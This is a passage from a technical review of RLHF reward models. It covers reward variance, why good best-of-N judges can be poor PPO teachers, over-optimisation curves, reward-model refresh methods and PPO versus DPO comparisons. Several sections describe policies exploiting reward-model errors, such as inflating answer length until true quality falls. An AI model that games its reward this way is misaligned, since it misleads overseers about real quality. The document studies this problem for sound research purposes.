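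The evidence for a separate effect of prompts is even weaker. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, a Tülu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data led to a policy that scored 58.5, 1 to 2 points below its counterparts. The two datasets also differ in more than their prompts. The Tülu data has about 270,000 pairs, compared with about 80,000 for Skywork, and includes completions from Tülu 3 8B SFT. Training the reward model on the policy's own completions may matter more than the prompts.

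Another difficulty is that each reported score comes from the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings. This is a reasonable way to give every reward model a fair chance, but it hides how the bad runs failed. A policy that barely moved from 54.1 would look much the same as one that rose to 56 and then collapsed. The gap remained when the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325, which ruled out the simple explanation that the KL penalty was too strong for these reward models.

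### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise copying a good reward model's data and training settings, but this can produce a reward model with a lower benchmark score. Reward models trained on the combined data scored about 72 on the Llama base and 68 on the Tülu base, but PPO scored around 5 points higher with the Tülu-based one.

Following the advice also takes little extra compute if the data are public. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch took 64 GPU-hours, whereas each PPO run used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. Training a matching reward model for one epoch would therefore add less than a tenth to the compute needed for a PPO run. However, if the owner of a good reward model has published only its parameters, developers have no training recipe to copy.

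### Why a good judge can be a poor teacher

The best-of-16 results make the PPO failure more puzzling. The completions in that test came from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the model PPO started from, and the three Llama-based reward models were better than the other 14 at choosing among them. So these three could distinguish the policy's good answers from its bad ones, at least on the test prompts and before any training. The explanation has to involve something that PPO needs and best-of-N selection does not.

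One possible explanation is the size of the gaps between scores. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so it would make the same choice from 9.99, 10.01, 10 and 10 as from 9, 11, 10 and 10. The plain policy gradient would be a hundred times smaller for the first set.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theorem about training time. Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. For the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount, training needs at least

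time ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the rise, the KL weight β, the maximum length of a completion and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound applies to the reward model's own score and also to the true quality it stands for. If the gaps between scores shrink by a factor of 100, V falls by a factor of 10,000 and the minimum time rises by a factor of about 22.

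The proof starts from the fact that a small reward variance gives a small gradient when a policy computes its probabilities with a softmax, the standard last step in a language model. To prove that training is slow, Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly after a few steps.

The theorem assumes an infinitesimally small learning rate and exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the slowness it describes. One remedy is to scale up the scores, since multiplying them all by 10 multiplies V by 100. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale in their experiments. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model's scores vary widely across text in general but are nearly equal for this policy's outputs, though dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can.

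Two further theorems concern a simplified policy in which each completion has its own parameter, so learning about one completion reveals nothing about another. For any such policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly and an almost wholly inaccurate one that improves it quickly. There are also pairs of reward models in which each model improves one group of policies quickly and another group arbitrarily slowly, even though all the policies start with the same true quality.

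That last result uses a simple construction in which a reward model gives a score of 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to everything else. For a policy that writes this answer 20% of the time, the reward variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.0001, and with the same C the minimum training time is about 12 times as long. A reward model that gives the 1 to a different excellent answer, which the second policy often writes, would suit that policy better. These extreme cases prove that such a mismatch is possible, but they do not show how often it occurs with real reward models.

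### Reward variance in real training runs

To test the idea on language models, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every completion. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabelled a preference dataset with its scores. They then trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and varied the share of prompts for which the preference pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model ranked completions exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table leaves out two intermediate mixtures.

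| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on the dataset's completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Exact rankings, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training the reward model on the policy's own completions doubled the reward variance and made the reward model more accurate on the text it would score. It also made the reward model perform worse on other models' completions, which a public benchmark uses.

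The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method with a leave-one-out baseline, and repeated each run three times. The reward model with exact rankings and squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models improved the policy more than ArmoRM's own scores did, whose variance was only 0.256. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

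Those correlations come from six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on, because the gains in true reward levelled off sooner, and could reverse, with the less accurate reward models.

A second experiment is closer to the choice a developer makes between public reward models. Razin and colleagues took four such models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, and used each to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward varied from policy to policy, and it was not always the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest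 rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

Reward variance therefore affects RL and depends on the policy. Whether it explains the Llama-based failures is unknown, because Malik and colleagues do not report it for their 17 reward models. It would be easy to measure by scoring a few hundred of the policy's completions before training. The final scores near 54.1 are consistent with a policy that hardly changed, but other explanations are possible because the scores come from the best checkpoints.

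One of the other explanations is that reward models favour text from their own lineage. When Malik and colleagues had reward models score completions from eight language models to 977 prompts, each group of reward models ranked text from its own base model or lineage higher than the other groups did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward a Tülu policy for sounding more like Llama, which would raise the score without improving the test results. A reward model from a different lineage than the policy might also lose accuracy sooner as the policy changes during training, and best-of-N selection would not reveal this either.

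### Errors that matter and errors that do not

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark accuracy is the wrong measure for RL because it counts every wrong ranking equally. In their analysis, an output's effect on the policy is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so a wrong score for an output the policy almost never writes has almost no effect, even with exact gradients. A benchmark built from many models' completions can penalise a reward model for errors on text that a given policy would never produce, and can miss errors on text that it produces often.

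Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer (true reward 0.5) 60% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. The upward push on the mediocre answer is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114, and the push on the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, about a sixteenth as much, so training first makes mediocre answers more common. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, the push on the excellent answer rises to 0.010 and the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative. Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, again for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

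They also used the theory to design versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by its likely harm. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted RL results better than plain accuracy, but in some settings the correlation was still weak. There does not yet seem to be a metric that reliably predicts how a reward model will perform in RL without running the RL.

An earlier study of plain accuracy, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. It found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The strength of the correlation also depended on how the study measured accuracy.

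Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) seem to disagree in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, since accuracy was the best predictor they found, but they used the reward models to label data for DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 completions to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine reward models marked its highest-scoring completion as chosen and another as rejected. The researchers trained Llama with DPO on each set of pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the results from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Their best measures correlated at nearly 0.8 with the users' ranking.

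This fits Razin and colleagues' account well. DPO trains only on which completion the reward model scored higher, not on the size of the gap, so a reward model with tiny gaps is as useful as any other with the same rankings. Best-of-N selection also depends only on rankings, and benchmarks predict the results of both methods better than they predict those of PPO. Frick and colleagues themselves warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

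Lineage was also a poor guide in their experiment. The starting model had an Arena score of 1178. Labels from InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from an unrelated family, raised it to 1204, while labels from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose base is close to the policy, left it at 1176. The margins of error are about 10 points, so the gain is probably real and the 2-point drop is within the margin of error. The nine reward models also differ in size, data and design, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lineage, but it shows that a reward model from an unrelated family can supply good labels.

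### Value models and tokenisers

A foreign reward model could also harm PPO through the value model, which many developers start as a copy of the reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends this because it can greatly improve the first gradients, and Ivison and colleagues do it too. Malik and colleagues took their learning rate and KL weight from Ivison and colleagues, but they don't state how they initialised the value model. If they followed the same practice, the Tülu policy trained with each Llama-based reward model also had a Llama-based value model, so both the scores and the baseline they were measured against came from a foreign model.

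The damage might not last long. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a value model that started from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 PPO steps to become accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how much longer a mismatched one takes. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model differed between policies even with RLOO, which has no value model, so the value model can't fully explain policy-dependent results in general. Repeating the Tülu experiment with RLOO or GRPO would show how much of the gap there came from the value model.

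Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared Tülu's tokeniser, which ruled out more distantly related models. A tokeniser turns text into numbered tokens, and each model family has its own numbering, so the token numbers from a Tülu policy would be gibberish to a reward model built on Qwen. The researchers considered mixing tokenisers too complicated to implement. Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for the software library they used, describes a check that stops training with an error when the policy and the reward model have vocabularies of different sizes.

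If the policy and the reward model use different tokenisers, experimenters can convert each completion back into text and tokenise it again for the reward model. This works when the reward model gives one score per completion. Razin and colleagues, for example, trained Llama and Pythia policies against reward models built on Gemma. Retokenising is much more awkward for a value model copied from the reward model, because the value model has to make a prediction at each of the policy's own tokens.

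### Borrowed reward models that worked

Reward models have transferred successfully in several other projects, though none repeats the Tülu comparison. OpenAI used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT policies of every size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that it produced policies as strong as those trained with much larger reward models, and that it made little difference whether the reward model started from GPT-3 or from the instruction-tuned model. The policies and the reward model all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so this is evidence that their sizes need not match. It also suggests that a difference in fine-tuning need not be as harmful as it was for Tülu.

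*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR, a reward model trained on a very large dataset to distinguish the outputs of different policies. PPO against the 7-billion-parameter version improved a Llama 3.1 model by an average of 9.0% over 20 benchmarks, while a conventional reward model ten times the size improved the same policy by only about 2%. However, POLAR scores completions against a reference answer to each prompt, an advantage that an ordinary reward model doesn't have. Athene-RM-8B is a more ordinary example. It did well in Frick and colleagues' experiment, and Lanchantin and colleagues later used it successfully with a related policy.

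Reward models can also transfer when they guide a search, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. *MASPRM* (2025) trained a reward model to score the intermediate steps of a team of Qwen agents, then used it without retraining to guide agents built on Llama 3.2 3B. Despite the different tokeniser, it improved their results by 8.7 to 13.0 points over a search guided by the agents' own probabilities. As in best-of-N selection, the reward model only compares options that the policy has already produced.

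The most recent evidence, from September 2026, suggests that sharing preference data may matter more than sharing a base model. *PoEM* (2026) predicts the outcome of RL by combining policies already trained against other reward models. One of its tests used five small reward models with Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 bases, all trained on the same preference data as a larger reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The policies trained against the small Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B reward models both scored well under the large one, and at least one of those two reward models must have come from outside the policy's family. The best of the five small reward models explained 84% of the variation in the large one's scores among completions to the same prompt, compared with 43% for the best of nine reward models from other groups.

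In the Tülu experiment, by contrast, reward models trained on the same preference data produced very different policies when their base models differed. *PoEM* measures a policy's success by its score from another reward model of the same family, trained on the same data, which may share the errors of the one used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues instead used independent tests, and a policy can score well on *PoEM*'s measure without improving on such tests.

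## Experiments in which the policy drifts away from a fixed reward model

Even a reward model with a suitable base and training data goes out of date, because its preference pairs compare completions written before RL began. RL then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of completion that no judge has compared. For example, PPO more than doubled the average answer length in the AlpacaFarm experiments, which Lang, Huang and Li (2024) cite in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. The reward model has to extrapolate to this new text, and RL exploits any errors it makes in doing so.

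### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from overoptimisation grows. They needed to know the true quality of many completions throughout training, and human judgements would have cost too much. Instead, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against a smaller model, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold model's score.

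The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This formula fitted the gold score well:

gold reward = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The starting policy has a gold reward of 0, d is the policy's distance from it, and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b. As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4:

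| Distance d | KL (d²) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The policy is worse than before training once d exceeds about 12.2. A developer watching only the small model's score would see steady improvement throughout the table.

Gao and colleagues link the constants *a* and *b* to different kinds of error. Random errors in the reward model waste part of the training on completions that score well by luck. This lowers *a* below what the reward model's own score would suggest, but can't by itself make the gold reward fall. They attribute *b* mostly to completions outside the reward model's training data, where a pattern that indicated quality in that data no longer does.

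Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. In the illustration, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More preference data also helped, but repeating the same data four times did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of dataset size. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance.

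A KL penalty didn't raise the curve either. It stopped the policy earlier along the same path, much as ending the run sooner would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The curve also helps explain why best-of-n selection can be a poor test of a reward model for RL. Selecting the best of n completions gives a KL distance from the starting policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and only 10 for n = 60,000. RL needs more KL than selection to achieve the same gain, so the distances aren't strictly comparable. Still, the best-of-16 tests by Malik and colleagues examined reward models close to the starting policy, where drift is unlikely to have done much harm.

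If developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model k times during training, the formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. In the illustration, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. The prediction can't hold for very many rounds because the formula fails close to the starting policy.

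These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the fitted constants have little relevance to current models. The gold and small reward models came from the same family and may share errors that human judges would notice. The experimental design has remained more useful than the constants, and later researchers have used it to test remedies.

### Why more data from the starting policy is not a cure

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the decline as *covariate shift* under a *misspecified* model. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule connecting them to the right answer stays the same. Here the policy writes different completions, but people's preferences haven't changed. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the rule exactly, so its best fit is a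 compromise that depends on which inputs it is fitted to.

Suppose the true quality of an answer of L hundred words is 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words, and the reward model can fit only a straight line. If the starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting line rises by 2 points per hundred words. A million more such answers would make the estimate of this slope more precise but would not change the slope itself. RL against this line makes the answers longer. Once they reach 250 to 350 words, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per hundred words, but the old reward model still rewards longer answers.

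Ackermann and colleagues make the same point in general terms. With unlimited pairs from the starting policy, training finds the reward model parameters θ° with the lowest loss on that policy's completions. RL needs the parameters θ* with the lowest loss on the current policy's completions. Typically, θ° matches θ* only before the first policy update. After that, the policy gradient calculated from θ° converges to the wrong value, however many completions the algorithm samples.

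The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent human preferences exactly. A correctly specified model would eventually learn those preferences from unlimited data, because a language model gives every completion some probability. But real datasets are finite and may contain no examples of what the policy later learns to write.

### Reweighting the old pairs

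Ackermann and colleagues' remedy uses the importance weights from policy gradient theory, but applies them to the reward model's training data. The loss on each preference pair gets the weight

w = π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) / ( π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x) )

where π₁ is the starting policy that wrote the pair and π is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. The judge's preference drops out of the ratio because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers. The method needs no new completions or labels, but it does need to know π₁, which rules out many public datasets.

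In the length example, reweighting would emphasise the starting policy's longest answers, which are around 150 words. The true slope there is 1, so the reward model would favour length less strongly. It would need answers of more than 200 words to learn that length eventually does harm, and the old data have none. The researchers' error bound is similarly limited because, although it shrinks as the dataset grows, it is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous after a long drift.

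In a toy task with a two-dimensional action and a very small reward model, the full weights worked as the theory predicts. Under ordinary PPO, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's actions, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Three rounds of reweighting and further training brought the policy close to the optimum.

For language models, the researchers had to compromise by retraining the reward model only once per 100,000 training samples, for two or three rounds in total, and by flattening the weights. They capped the ratio at about 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair gets a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that has become e⁵⁰ times less probable still gets 0.95. After each round they reset the value model and made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reasoning that the reward model was now accurate near that policy.

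The resulting policies were better, especially at summarising Reddit posts. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method (averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points). In single runs on the same task, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia 6.9B, which was trained with GRPO. On a chatbot task the gains were only about 3 points. A Pythia 1B run took 19% longer with the new method, 653 minutes instead of 549 on eight GPUs.

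An ablation with a single seed raises doubts about how much of this comes from reweighting:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value model | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. If the ordinary PPO policy had already passed its peak, allowing it to move further should have made it worse. The ordinary PPO run therefore probably stopped short of the peak, limited more by the penalty than by an outdated reward model. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also raised the gold score, though not to the level of the full method.

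The other 4.2 points may come from reweighting, but the evidence is weak. Flattening powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates of 74.4%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no trend, so differences of 4 points may be noise. The ablation also has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. Retraining alone might help, because a new reward model may not have quite the same errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

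### Refreshing the reward model without new labels

Reweighting can only change how much each existing example counts. Other methods update the reward model using the policy's new completions, and they differ in how they compensate for the lack of human labels for those completions.

Lang and colleagues' Reward Learning on Policy was an early example. After an ordinary PPO run, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a separate model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen completion and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the answer a model gives most consistently is probably the best. The researchers retrain the reward model on these pairs and the human ones, then train a new policy against it. A second variant uses the new answers to improve the reward model's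 internal representations without creating labels, and its gains were slightly smaller.

Wu and Choudhury (2025) developed DIAL, described in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, mainly to carry preferences from one kind of text to another, such as from English to Korean. In one experiment, they treated the old preference data and the policy's latest completions as the two kinds of text. An additional network, the critic, learned to tell them apart from the reward model's internal representations, while the reward model learned to make them indistinguishable and still rank the old pairs correctly. They hoped this would place good new completions near good old ones. They repeated this training after every PPO epoch.

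*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes while processing a completion. The researchers found that these vectors differ more between a preferred and a rejected completion than between two preferred or two rejected completions. At each RL step, the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight completions form a new preference pair, and an additional loss term sharpens the differences between scores within the group. This training updates only the reward model's scoring layer and a small added module.

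*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, which adds a component to the reward model that predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. SAVE uses this prediction as an anchor, counting completions that score above it as good and those below it as bad. At first it uses only completions that score at least 1.1 points from the anchor, and this threshold falls to zero halfway through training. Training moves the good completions' scores further above the anchor and the bad ones' further below it.

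| Method | Source of the new signal | Added cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Learning on Policy (Lang and colleagues) | Agreement among the policy's answers | A second reward model and a second PPO run | Win rate from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges |
| DIAL (Wu and Choudhury) | Similarity between new completions and labelled old ones | A critic network, and retraining after every PPO epoch | Faster learning and better held-out results on a test of when to refuse, shown as curves |
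| R2M (Huang and colleagues) | The policy's hidden states and the reward model's own scores | A small module trained at every step; described as negligible | Length-controlled win rate up by 2.9 to 6.1 points |
| SAVE (Wang and colleagues) | The reward model's own scores relative to the anchor | 26 to 29 hours, and 50 to 62 GB of peak GPU memory | Length-controlled win rate up by about 1.5 points |

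The gains aren't comparable across rows, because the policies, opponents and judges differ. Wang and colleagues tested R2M and SAVE in the same setting, with Qwen3 4B as the policy, and found small differences. GRPO with a fixed reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, R2M 52.0% and SAVE 53.3%. A fresh policy trained against SAVE's finished reward model did slightly better, at 54.2%, so the reward model also benefited a policy that had not helped to produce it.

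The same experiments contain a possible sign of over-optimisation. On a second test, Arena-Hard, the starting policy's win rate was 31.9%. Training against the fixed reward model lowered it to 30.2%, while SAVE raised it to 33.5%.

Reward Learning on Policy has a mixed record. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for it, so they wrote their own version. On the summarisation task, it averaged 57.1% over three seeds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. Its standard deviation was 9.7 points, so the lower average may be due to chance, but the method clearly wasn't a reliable improvement.

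### Correcting errors or spreading them

A label derived from the reward model's own score contains no new information about what people want. Suppose the reward model scores a padded answer 8 and a better, concise answer 7. A pair built from these scores marks the padded answer as chosen, and training the reward model on that pair widens the gap, making the model more confident but no more accurate.

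When Wang and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring completions in their baselines, as R2M does but without the hidden states, the reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks stayed at about 76%. In one of their examples, the policy had to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. It answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", both correct, which scored 7.47 and 7.72. Pairing these answers teaches the reward model that the first is worse, based only on the wording.

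SAVE avoided the mistake because both scores were above the anchor of 5.38. The margin for error seems narrow. When the researchers replaced the learned anchor with each group's actual average score, the reward model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to about 69%. If all the answers in a group are correct, some will usually score below their average, and this version labels those as bad. SAVE's anchor learns to predict the same average, so its success must depend on how its predictions differ from the exact average.

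Refreshing the reward model can still correct some errors. SAVE raised the benchmark average to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another, compared with 76.4% for further training on old preference data. Huang and colleagues report a larger improvement for R2M, from 72.3% to 77.4% and 78.6%, on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training prompts. The hidden states seem to contribute useful information. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5%, but only 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, below the 28.4% of ordinary RL. Updating only the scoring layer on its own scores reached 31.0%.

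Self-labelling can work partly because some of a reward model's errors are random, so training on its more confident judgements may improve the uncertain ones. Consistent errors are harder to remove, and they are also the ones a policy can exploit over thousands of updates. The other signals can also fail. If most of a policy's ten answers share a misconception, Reward Learning on Policy marks the misconception as chosen. DIAL can go wrong when the share of bad answers changes. If half of the old completions were bad but 90% of the new ones are, making the two sets indistinguishable forces some bad new completions to resemble good old ones. Wu and Choudhury themselves warn that the reward model can learn a shortcut that aligns the two sets without transferring the right concept.

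The accuracy figures for SAVE and R2M come from fixed benchmark texts, so they don't establish how accurate the reward models are on the drifted policy's own completions. The policy results rely on language models as judges, which may give higher scores for some of the same superficial features as the reward model does. A more direct test would use a gold reward model to score the latest policy's completions before and after each refresh, and count both the errors that disappear and the new ones. Human labels on recent completions remain the more dependable remedy, and Meta regularly collected new preferences while developing Llama 2.

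### Over-optimisation in DPO

Drift can also harm DPO because its implicit reward comes from the same kind of fixed preference pairs, even though it has no separate reward model to go out of date.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether DPO and related methods follow the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RL. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward model, the same formula fitted the relationship between KL distance and win rate, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Excess length is therefore only one way DPO can over-optimise.

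Ackermann and colleagues also saw DPO get worse with longer training on the summarisation task, so they reported its results after 100,000 samples instead of the full dataset. They suggest it may have overfitted to the training prompts, but did not test this. Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, is meant to reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to pairs the current policy would be likely to write. Its weights use only the current policy's probability, which is one part of the full importance weight. The variant still raised the average win rate of Pythia 1B from 43.7% to 47.0%, but it also got worse with longer training.

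## Comparisons of PPO and DPO on the same preference data

RL and DPO can both over-optimise, so over-optimisation alone doesn't show which makes better use of a given set of preference pairs. The direct test is to train the same starting model with each method on the same labels. Ivison and colleagues ran the main early comparison in 2024 and found a small lead for PPO. Other studies have found anything from a large lead for PPO to no lead.

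### Five datasets and one starting model

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets: StackExchange answers ranked by users' votes; votes from Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements of how helpful and harmless a chatbot's answers are; and Nectar and UltraFeedback, two sets of AI-written answers judged by AI. They cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs each. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, also starting from Tülu 2 13B, and used the prompts from those pairs for RL. Because the policy and the reward model started from the same model, the mismatch that Malik and colleagues later found should not have hurt PPO.

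The scores below are averages over six skill categories, which together cover 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five differences in their table gives p = 0.04. But each score appears to come from a single run. Their appendix reports 61.7 for the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback, half a point below the 62.2 in their main results. That discrepancy is close to PPO's average lead, so only repeated runs of both methods could confirm the lead.

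The differences in some skills were also larger than the average difference. PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The other two categories, factuality and instruction following, were level.

PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena votes. Training on them lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The coding lead is more consistent, since PPO was ahead on all five datasets. More than half of that lead comes from DPO lowering the coding score, from 45.1 to an average of 43.5, while PPO raised it to 46.4. The Nectar dataset accounts for much of the difference in both reasoning and truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues suggest that PPO helped with reasoning because the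 PPO-trained models wrote out intermediate steps far more often.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters raised PPO's best score from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. With Llama 3 8B as the base, DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. (The text of the paper has DPO ahead in this experiment, which its own results contradict.)

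### The settings PPO needed

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found larger gaps. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with each method and had GPT-4 compare the answers. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. DPO improved to 95.8% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers and removed every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, but its answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to the mismatch between the model's own outputs and the completions in the preference data. They also give a proof that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of that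 loss's minima. In their example, the reference model never gives a certain answer and no pair contains it, yet a model trained with DPO can still give it 90% of the time. This is an extreme case, because a real language model gives every answer some probability, but in a small simulation DPO still raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

The most dramatic results come from programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, PPO raised the success rate of Code Llama 34B from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero. The two methods did not use the same preference data, since PPO's reward came from running each new program against test cases, whereas DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The DPO model ended up writing meaningless code, which suggests a failed training run as much as a limit of the method. In another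 experiment, on the APPS programming problems, DPO trained on programs that the model had written and the tests had labelled, but the resulting model still did worse than the starting model.

PPO needed three additions to do this well. *Advantage normalisation* rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Larger batches average out more of the sampling noise. The last addition makes the reference model a moving average of the policy's parameters, so that it slowly follows the policy and the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to where it began.

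| Training (each row adds to the one above) | HH-RLHF reward | Introductory APPS problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| Advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| Larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| Moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |

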